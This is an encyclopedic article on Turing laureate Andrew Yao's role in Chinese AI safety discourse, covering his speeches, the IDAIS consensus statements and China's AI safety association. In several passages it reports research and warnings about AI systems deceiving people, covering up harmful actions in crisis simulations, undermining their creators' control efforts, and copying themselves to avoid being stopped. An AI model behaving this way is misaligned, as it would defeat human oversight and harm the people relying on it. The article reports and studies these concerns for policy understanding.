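# Andrew Yao's influence on Chinese AI safety discourse and policy

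## Yao's standing in China and his warnings about AI

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, Yao Qizhi in pinyin) is a theoretical computer scientist, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is also one of the bluntest Chinese voices on catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a society or humanity, caused by people misusing AI or losing control of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. His warnings mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the artificial general intelligence (AGI) he expects to follow, which could match people across most intellectual work.

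Yao's case bears on the wider question of whether a scientist in China can influence the state's policy on a technology that its leaders badly want. His speeches, the statements he signed and the positions he holds are on record, but the claim that any of them changed a policy is an inference and much harder to support.

### Career and posts

A native of Shanghai, Yao moved to the United States in 1967 and in 2000 won the Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computer science. The award recognized his work in the theory of computation, as Jin (2025) notes in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Researchers in that field study what computers can do in principle and how much time, memory or communication it takes. One strand of Yao's work, secure multi-party computation, allows several parties to compute a joint result without showing one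 another their data. The Taiwanese commentator 陳 (2026), in *知彼知己*, counts it among the mathematical foundations of privacy protection in today's AI. Cryptographers go beyond testing a protocol and prove, from stated assumptions, that no attacker with limited computing power can break it. Yao's later complaint about AI stems from this practice of requiring proof.

According to The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions*, Yao returned to China in 2004 after almost 40 years abroad. He joined Tsinghua and a year later set up the undergraduate computer science programme now called the Yao Class. It is extremely selective, and its graduates are a large part of his reputation. They include all three founders of Megvii, a Chinese company known for facial recognition. 陳 also reports graduates at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and compares the programme to Whampoa,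 the academy that trained a generation of Chinese army officers in the 1920s. 陳's claim that Yao's teaching shaped the technical staff of newer model developers such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI is less specific, since 陳 names no one.

Yao added a second undergraduate class, for AI, in 2019, and in 2024 he became the first dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the college's declared aims are to do pioneering research and train top talent. Yao remains dean of the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which houses the Yao Class. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists him as head of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute.

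In June 2024 Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, replied to a letter from Yao, and state media published the reply. Yao's letter described his two decades of teaching and research and declared his resolve to serve the country's rejuvenation, according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). The Chinese text of Xi's reply, 习 (2024), *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信*, is dated 11 June and is hardly longer than a paragraph. Xi praises Yao for serving his country out of patriotism and for his results in teaching and research. He asks Yao to continue this work by finding new ways to train innovative people at home, working across disciplines, and contributing to China's self-reliance in science and technology.

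The letter doesn't mention AI or safety, and Xinhua's account mentions AI only in Yao's job title. The letter is therefore good evidence that the leadership values him as a teacher and a patriot who returned to China, but not that it had taken up his warnings. The letter may still have made those warnings safer to voice, though nobody has documented such an effect.

### Why a scientist's word can count

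In the United States, technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that company heads in China are less eager and less able to shape the debate there. Academics have much of that influence instead. They tend to make up the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them while a policy is still taking shape. Singer and colleagues write that academics are often the main conduits for policy ideas and that some advise high-level party leaders directly. The party also influences universities, whose presidents are generally party officials, so their research priorities seldom stray far from national ones.

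It is less clear how much of this applies to Yao himself. Sheehan calls him "perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China" and says that his word carries weight in policy circles. But some of his peers have more formal access. Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University and the director of a large AI laboratory, is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen top officials. Singer and colleagues list seats on government AI committees in their profiles of two other scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Their profile of Yao lists the prize, the letter from Xi, the deanships and the students, but no such seat. Any influence he has would come mainly through prestige and personal contact, which leave few traces in public documents.

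The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers how to interpret the public statements of three of Yao's peers, and its reasoning also applies to him. Prudent people in China do not contradict the party line, and prominent people may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable freedom to speak their minds on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its view, and AI risk has been one of these. The essay acknowledges that some scientists may take up safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, and considers this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. It doubts that the scientists are putting on a show for foreigners, because much of the discussion takes place in Chinese, before Chinese audiences, and is not publicized abroad.

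The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers have to work out which from the context. For years senior party leaders have called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan concludes from the context that they had in mind national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though the translation "safe, reliable and controllable" will make English readers think of systems that might escape human control. The word also covers the censorship of political content and the protection of computer networks, so an official text that calls for AI *anquan* may have nothing to do with Yao's concerns.

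### The warnings from 2020 to 2026

Sheehan dates Yao's first public references to AI safety to around 2020, but does not name a talk, an audience or an argument. On that dating, Yao raised the subject before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it fashionable in China and elsewhere.

In 2023, Yao warned about AI more often and with greater urgency. So did other senior figures, including the dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a former president of the internet company Baidu. Yao's most visible statements that year were a paper with fellow Turing laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a joint declaration from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that he helped found.

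Yao gave his starkest individual warning in July 2024, about three weeks after Xi's letter, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. WAIC is China's most prominent annual AI gathering, and that year it doubled as a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Singer and colleagues quote him from the recording of the opening ceremony. He told the audience that people had "suddenly found a way to create a new species" many times more powerful than they are, and asked whether they could be sure of living with it. If they did nothing, he said, there was no question that "we are going to be eliminated". He said the destruction might come from the nature of the computer itself or from malicious people.

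When Yao used the word "eliminated", he was predicting what would follow from inaction. He argued from the difference in power between people and AI, but in the quoted passage he does not explain why a more capable system would act against people. The other route, through malicious users, needs no such explanation. Sheehan reports that Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, both argued at the conference for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety. But Wen Gao, who had written about catastrophic outcomes three years earlier, described AGI at the same event as a distant possibility.

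Yao spoke more hopefully in February 2025, in a keynote to an international audience in Paris. The event launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. Yao emphasized the growing number of technical safety teams in China, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

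By June 2025 Yao was warning that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and calling for attention to "existential risks". The English version of his remarks reached many foreign readers through *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. MIRI collected statements in the memo to show that China would cooperate, and it credits this one to a report by Vanessa Cai in the *South China Morning Post* of 24 June 2025. The memo leaves out where Yao was speaking, who was listening and what grounds he gave, so the quotation is weaker evidence than the Shanghai speech, which was recorded. In March, researchers from two institutes that Yao leads had contributed to a paper that tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated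 decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and those with stronger reasoning were often more prone to deceive, according to Concordia AI's summary. It is unclear from the quotation alone whether Yao had this work in mind.

A month later, at WAIC 2025, Yao made his most distinctive argument. He told the business news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than people had expected and would bring many commercial applications. Safety therefore mattered more, he said, because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Someone who designs a sorting algorithm can prove that it will put any list in order. A large language model gets its behaviour from training on data, and its developers can test it on many inputs but have no theorem that covers the rest. Good test results therefore give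 limited assurance about how a system will behave in new situations, and even less if the system can deceive its testers.

Yao was more reserved about loss of control than he had been the year before. In Jin's account, he attributed to "several experts" the view that once AGI arrives, AI may become smarter than people and hard to control. He added that nobody can predict what AI will do to society, and that people everywhere can live better provided that safety governance works. He recommended Shanghai as a world centre for such governance. GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), a brief news item in English, reports that he called the task "long-term, systematic and theoretical". It uses the phrase "AI security governance" where Jin writes "safety governance", because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". 宋 (2025), writing in the industry paper China Electronics News,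 reports that Yao also told the conference that AI technology is concentrated in a few countries and companies, and that he wanted international cooperation to spread its benefits to everyone. This is close to the Chinese government's own language on AI, and it shows that he can place his concerns inside the official agenda.

He went further in October 2025, when he joined more than a hundred AI experts in signing an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligent systems, as Digitimes reported. Almost any government or company could accept the phrase "safety governance", but a pause would require developers to give something up.

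Yao's talks at WAIC 2026 dealt instead with AI's effects on research and education. On 18 July he shared a stage with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography and the newest Turing laureate, at a forum on science and the physical world. Yao said that AI would be completely different in five years. *知名院士，发出警醒* (王, 2026), a China Newsweek report, presents his message as a wake-up call, but the danger he described was that scientists and universities would fall behind. He argued that applying AI to almost any field can now produce surprising results, but that these easy gains will not last because AI will keep raising the standard for research. In his view, what matters is how people form better teams with AI, and even Tsinghua or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will stay at the front only if teachers and students adapt quickly. At a second forum, on the future of the university,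 he forecast a major breakthrough in education within three to five years.

The two fullest accounts differ on who predicted an "AI scientist" that forms hypotheses, designs experiments and draws conclusions. 愛傳媒's *圖靈獎得主上海論AI未來* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of mainland reports, attributes the prediction to Yao himself, while 王 attributes it to a trends report from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Yao does not mention extinction, deception or loss of control in either account, although Xi had raised loss of control in his address at the same conference the day before. These accounts are weak evidence that Yao had changed his mind, because the forums were about research and teaching, journalists choose what to report, and his own institute publicised a new IDAIS declaration on loss of control the same year, in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign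 the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Teacher of the people who build it

Yao warns about machines more powerful than people, and he trains some of those who will build them. In the speeches and interviews above, as reported, he never discusses his own part in this. The closest he comes is his statement in July 2025 that people will be better off if safety governance works. This suggests that he thinks advanced AI is worth having but still needs safety work. If so, training strong researchers is part of the solution. His 2024 plea to shift research towards safety fits this reading. So does his description of AI safety as theoretical work, which would need the kind of mathematically trained students that the Yao Class selects.

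A practical difficulty with his position, as reconstructed here, is that graduates who can work on guarantees for AI systems can also work on making the systems stronger, and companies compete hard to hire people for the second kind of work. The College of AI's declared aims, research and talent, do not commit it to either. In his letter, Xi asked for home-grown talent and technological self-reliance, which favours work on capability. Yao has not visibly lost favour because of his warnings. At WAIC 2026, two years after he had spoken there of humanity's elimination, he chaired the conference's new academic meeting, which he hoped would bring the world's leading scholars together to advance basic research in AI.

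## The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Yao's speeches contain few specific policy demands. He has endorsed many more by signing joint statements with other scientists. Most of these statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

### How the dialogues work

Yao founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and fellow Turing laureate; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who set up Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI, a Californian AI safety non-profit, organized the first meeting. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) described the meeting's purpose as building a shared understanding of the risks,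 informing talks between governments and preparing cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI, has run the later meetings with different partners. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS, but people from these labs take part. The head of Zhipu AI, the head of research at the Chinese internet company ByteDance and a researcher at the American company Anthropic have signed statements.

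Most of the other participants are computer scientists or scholars of AI governance. The Chinese signatories closest to the government have included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the two scholars who sit on government committees. They also include two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, who signed in Shanghai.

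The meetings last two to four days. Participants discuss technical and political questions and write a short consensus statement, which they sign and publish in English and Chinese. In Beijing and Shanghai, they then presented the statement to Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice to a group of policymakers. Because the statements are joint, an outsider cannot tell which demands came from Yao.

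| Meeting | Dates | Organizers and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks from frontier AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Safety as a global public good |
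| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Yao has signed all five statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him as a signatory of the first four, and Tsinghua University names him among the experts who signed the fifth in London. He was also a host in Shanghai through his Qi Zhi Institute, and two of its other researchers signed the statement there.

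### What the five statements asked for

The signatories in Oxford proposed compulsory registration of models above a set level of capability, monitoring of large data centres and independent audits, so that governments could see more of what developers were doing. They also wanted red lines, which they did not yet list, and immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

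The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the statement in English and Chinese. In English, the signatories wrote that AI "may" pose an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, in the coming decades. The Chinese wording is stronger and means that it will. The Chinese signatories evidently did not tone down the warning for readers at home. Yao's comment to the press was milder and stressed the need to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI".

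The list of red lines followed five months later in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five, and the signatories described the list as incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Unless people explicitly approve and assist, AI systems should be unable to make copies of themselves, upgrade themselves or build other systems that are as capable or more so.
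- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** AI systems should be unable to carry out, on their own, cyberattacks that do heavy financial damage or comparable harm.
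- **Deception.** AI systems should be unable to keep misleading the people who design or regulate them about how likely or able they are to cross any of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having these abilities, even if it never uses them, so testers would have to search for hidden capabilities as well as watch behaviour. Regulators would also need definitions of words such as "unduly" and "substantially" before they could apply the lines, and the signatories themselves called for methods to make the lines usable. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. To enforce the lines across borders, they suggested giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found their regulations up to standard.

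On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This is FAR.AI's own account of an event that its project organized, and it names no official or ministry. The Financial Times, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, treated the officials' presence as a signal of tacit official endorsement. It is safer to conclude only that the government allowed the meeting and let officials hear the case for red lines, since officials can attend a meeting just to listen and no serving Chinese official signed the statement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part,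 described "remarkable agreement" in remarks quoted by Silicon UK, but he was referring to the forum, where most people had come because they already took the risks seriously.

In Venice the signatories turned to the institutions that would have to enforce such lines. They called AI safety a global public good. In economics, a public good benefits even those who pay nothing towards it, so each country is tempted to spend too little. The English text from Oxford had already used the phrase, but the Chinese version had only "common interest"; the Chinese version from Venice uses the economists' term. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities.

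IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registration, incident reports and emergency plans. Developers whose models passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve it before training or deployment could continue. Governments and philanthropists would also pay for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims without trusting it. Possible tools include audit trails in software and mechanisms on AI chips.

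The Venice signatories argued that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee its safety. Yao himself made much the same argument ten months later, when he told Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Few other passages in the joint texts match his own statements so closely.

By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories regarded deception as a present problem. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They did not say that any system had crossed the Beijing line, which requires consistent deception about the other dangers. They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body could verify. They also wanted more research on making systems safe by design rather than adding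 safeguards later.

The meeting ended just before WAIC 2025, and the participants again presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference calls the text the "Shanghai Consensus" and reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel and Turing laureate who had signed it, discussed AI safety privately with government officials.

In London in April 2026, the signatories focused on people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the whole statement. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They said biological misuse was developing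 more slowly, but AI systems were outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

The signatories proposed more practical remedies than the earlier meetings had. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, and to set these levels in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also wanted trusted defenders to get early access to powerful models so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Delaying release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot take them back. To guard against biological attacks, the signatories wanted developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, and governments to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

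These demands show how outdated the Beijing list had become. In 2024 the scientists wanted no AI system to be capable of serious autonomous cyberattacks. Two years later they were asking who should have access to systems with advanced attack capabilities, and thought some damage was now likely. Loss of control, a central concern in Beijing and Shanghai, appears in the London text only as a later danger, for which the cyber problem should serve as a warning. The request for a third of research budgets is also absent. The signatories said they focused on the cyber threat because it was urgent. Another reason may be that rival governments can agree more easily on keeping weapons from terrorists than on restraining their own developers.

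### The *Science* paper and other signatures

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao co-wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others, also calls for a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. It came out as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its other authors include Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

The paper begins with the race among companies to build general AI systems that act on their own. Developers train such systems with a reward signal that scores good behaviour but rarely captures everything they intend. A system may therefore learn to pursue something else, and a sufficiently capable one could gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers to avoid being stopped. The paper said that AI systems might outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next, and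 that unchecked progress could end in human extinction. Yet only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

They proposed that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then accept the same policy. They also said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it.

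The Chinese translation on the website of Tsinghua's school of public policy is weaker in places. It omits the demand that regulators protect whistleblowers and require incident reports, and it has governments manage development, where the English has them "license" it. The translator may only have been abridging, but Chinese readers of that version get a milder programme than the one Yao signed.

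Yao was also a senior adviser to the interim international scientific report on AI safety of May 2024, which Bengio chaired, and the 2026 edition lists him again. Advisers do not vouch for every finding, so this role is weaker evidence of his opinions than a signature. He also sits, with Xue and Zhang, on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

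Yao also signed two appeals from autumn 2025. One is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which lists him as "Andrew Chi-Chih Yao". It calls on governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. Its organizers endorse no particular line, so he committed to less by signing it than he did by signing in Beijing.

The other is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025 that Digitimes described as a call for a pause. Its wording is tougher, and its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.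 The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, names Yao among the signatories in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

### How American advocates use his words

Yao's statements also have an audience in Washington, where opponents of an AI race have to answer the objection that China would never slow down. MIRI published several versions of a memo on China during 2026 to answer this objection. The memo opens by claiming that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI describes CnAISDA, the network launched in Paris, as "China's own AI safety institute". It counts Yao, Xue and Zeng among the network's leaders and adds that all three have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. An American reader could easily infer that the Chinese state shares their concern.

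Yao's signatures on the IDAIS statements are good evidence that Chinese officials tolerate his view, but not that they share it. Russell has signed the same statements, and nobody treats his signature as US policy. Inferring policy from a signature seems more natural in China's case because outsiders often assume that prominent people there speak only with permission, but Chinese experts have had more freedom than that on AI risk.

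The memo also quotes officeholders and official documents, which are better evidence. The October update added a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee to those in MIRI's July version. The memo also includes Xi's call at WAIC 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", but commentators in DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear from the speech whether China's leaders worry about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in the way that the international safety community does. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech had leaned towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power.

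Governments can commit themselves only through their own talks. *AISN #82* reports that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI around Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The dialogue began almost three years after the first IDAIS meeting, and there is no evidence that the scientists' statements led to it.

Xue and Zeng had already made their case at the end of April 2026, at a public panel on Capitol Hill about existential risk from AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Yao did not speak. Zeng told the panel that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way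 to do so.

Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together to meet the threat. Xue answered that it had tried, but not enough and not very effectively, according to the transcript in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than its governance, and geopolitical rivalry. He rejected the idea of a race between the two countries and suggested that they work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

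Xue also said that China tries to balance innovation and safety when regulating AI at home. He said its regulators avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. This part of his evidence is less convenient for American campaigners. MIRI's memo quotes his remark that international efforts are fragmented but leaves out his account of Chinese regulation.

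## Tsinghua colleagues, Concordia AI and Chinese safety research groups

Xue Lan has advised the Chinese government on AI for years, so he could tell Sanders's panel how Chinese regulators work. Yao has no comparable advisory post on record, so colleagues like Xue are his most likely route to policymakers.

### Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers by outside observers Singer, Elmgren and Guest, describes a division of labour among three people at Tsinghua: Yao lends scientific credibility, Xue knows the policy system, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, speaks in public. The three may never have agreed on these roles, but their positions fit them.

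Xue heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which recommends AI rules for China, studies other countries' rules and organizes international conferences. He chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, but do not say what he has advised it on.

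Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute, I-AIIG, according to the introduction to the Chinese translation of the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues. Zhang Ya-Qin, another founder of IDAIS, also sits on the committee. Such committees normally advise on research, and Xue runs the institute, so the post does not show that Yao shapes its policy recommendations, though it gives Yao and Xue an ongoing reason to work together.

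They have also promoted the same ideas. Xue led the drafting of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later Yao and the other scientists in Venice built their joint statement around that phrase. The English text from Oxford had already used it in 2023, so the dates do not establish who borrowed it from whom.

Fu leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to the centre's report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). That was four years before Yao and his co-founders held their first dialogue. In 2019 Fu also led the drafting of principles stating that AI should be *anquan* and controllable.

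The allies disagree about open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect. In February 2025 Fu argued in the *South China Morning Post* that these models have a safety advantage over closed ones because openness helps people find problems, though she conceded that they may be easier to misuse. She was answering Bengio, who had warned that releasing powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Her argument suits Chinese companies, many of which release their models openly. The London statement that Yao signed in 2026 would be harder on them, because it called for developers to delay releasing models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

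Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the fourth person Singer and colleagues profile as a builder of China's safety institute. He has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council on the risk of extinction. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which made him a potential rival when Chinese groups began competing for the role of national institute.

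### From rival bids to the Paris launch

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. These government-backed bodies are meant to reduce AI risks, often by testing advanced models. China gave no sign of wanting one until June 2024, when Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference and several Chinese speakers responded warmly.

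Several groups then tried to claim the role. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. A Shanghai group started in July, and Zeng's Beijing institute followed in September. In a speech at the United Nations that month, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) traces a website with almost exactly this name, in Chinese, to September 2024. The website listed no people or member organizations.

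In November 2024, ten members of a new international network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina attributes this at least partly to the delay in creating a Chinese institute, but leaves open whether the organizers would have admitted one.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Some accounts give a launch date of June 2025, which is wrong and may come from confusion with the publication of Singer and colleagues' study that month. I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Concordia AI reports that Xue introduced the association and Yao gave the keynote. Fu promoted the association at another event in Paris and in her newspaper article, although CnAISDA's website did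 not mention her.

Yao's part in the launch is therefore well documented, but his part in the negotiations before it is not. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, credit a group of policy entrepreneurs (people who use their position and contacts to get an idea onto the government's agenda) that includes Yao. But they describe no meeting at which he won over an official, and they think the government backed the association mainly because the scientists' plan suited its existing aim of gaining a place in international talks.

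CnAISDA has eight founding institutions:

- **Universities and an academy institute:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government think tanks:** the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

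The government avoided choosing one winner by bringing several institutions together. Neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor the rival Shanghai group is a founder, though the association's website lists Zeng as an expert. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which supports industry bodies such as the semiconductor association and had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest its role may be to advocate for development alongside the members concerned with safety.

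Yao's institutions benefited from this arrangement. Tsinghua and his Shanghai institute are two of CnAISDA's eight members, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

### What the association does

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and also advises the government. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models, though three of its members did: the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

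CnAISDA's relationship with the state was also unclear at first. Fu wrote that it had government support, but no official had publicly confirmed this at the launch. By October 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed it, according to AI Frontiers. This makes CnAISDA the clearest case of the state endorsing a body that Yao helped to build, though the endorsement came with few resources.

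The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris resembles the IDAIS statements in several places. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and more spending on safety research. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. A threshold gives regulators a fixed point at which to act. The association's name also puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

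At WAIC in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed subjects such as technical verification and systemic risks from AI agents, according to AI Frontiers. Companies also renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA. DeepSeek had signed the original version in December 2024 but was missing from the new one.

A year later the association organized a closed-door workshop at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Yao's, Xue's and Fu's institutes at Tsinghua were among the co-hosts. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

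Yao opened the workshop and named three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The university's summary does not define the last two, but they presumably refer to systems that escape control while working on long tasks and to people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. He said AI safety depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations.

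These remarks help explain why he reportedly did not mention loss of control in his public talks at the same conference. He still raised it in front of specialists and foreign guests on 18 July, the day of his public appearance with Brassard.

The workshop also suggests that the association now takes more interest in testing. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability, Xu Wei of Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a scale for rating how well organizations manage safety. But the speakers were presenting their own institutions' work. CnAISDA still appears to be a meeting place for people who test models, with no sign that it can make Chinese companies submit to tests.

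### Safety research from Yao's institutes

The best-documented safety research from Yao's institutes is *Nuclear Deployed*, a crisis-simulation study by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025). They first posted it on 17 February 2025, six days after the Paris launch. They tested whether an AI agent, a language model that makes decisions and acts on them, would choose a catastrophic action without being prompted to misbehave, and whether it would then lie about what it had done.

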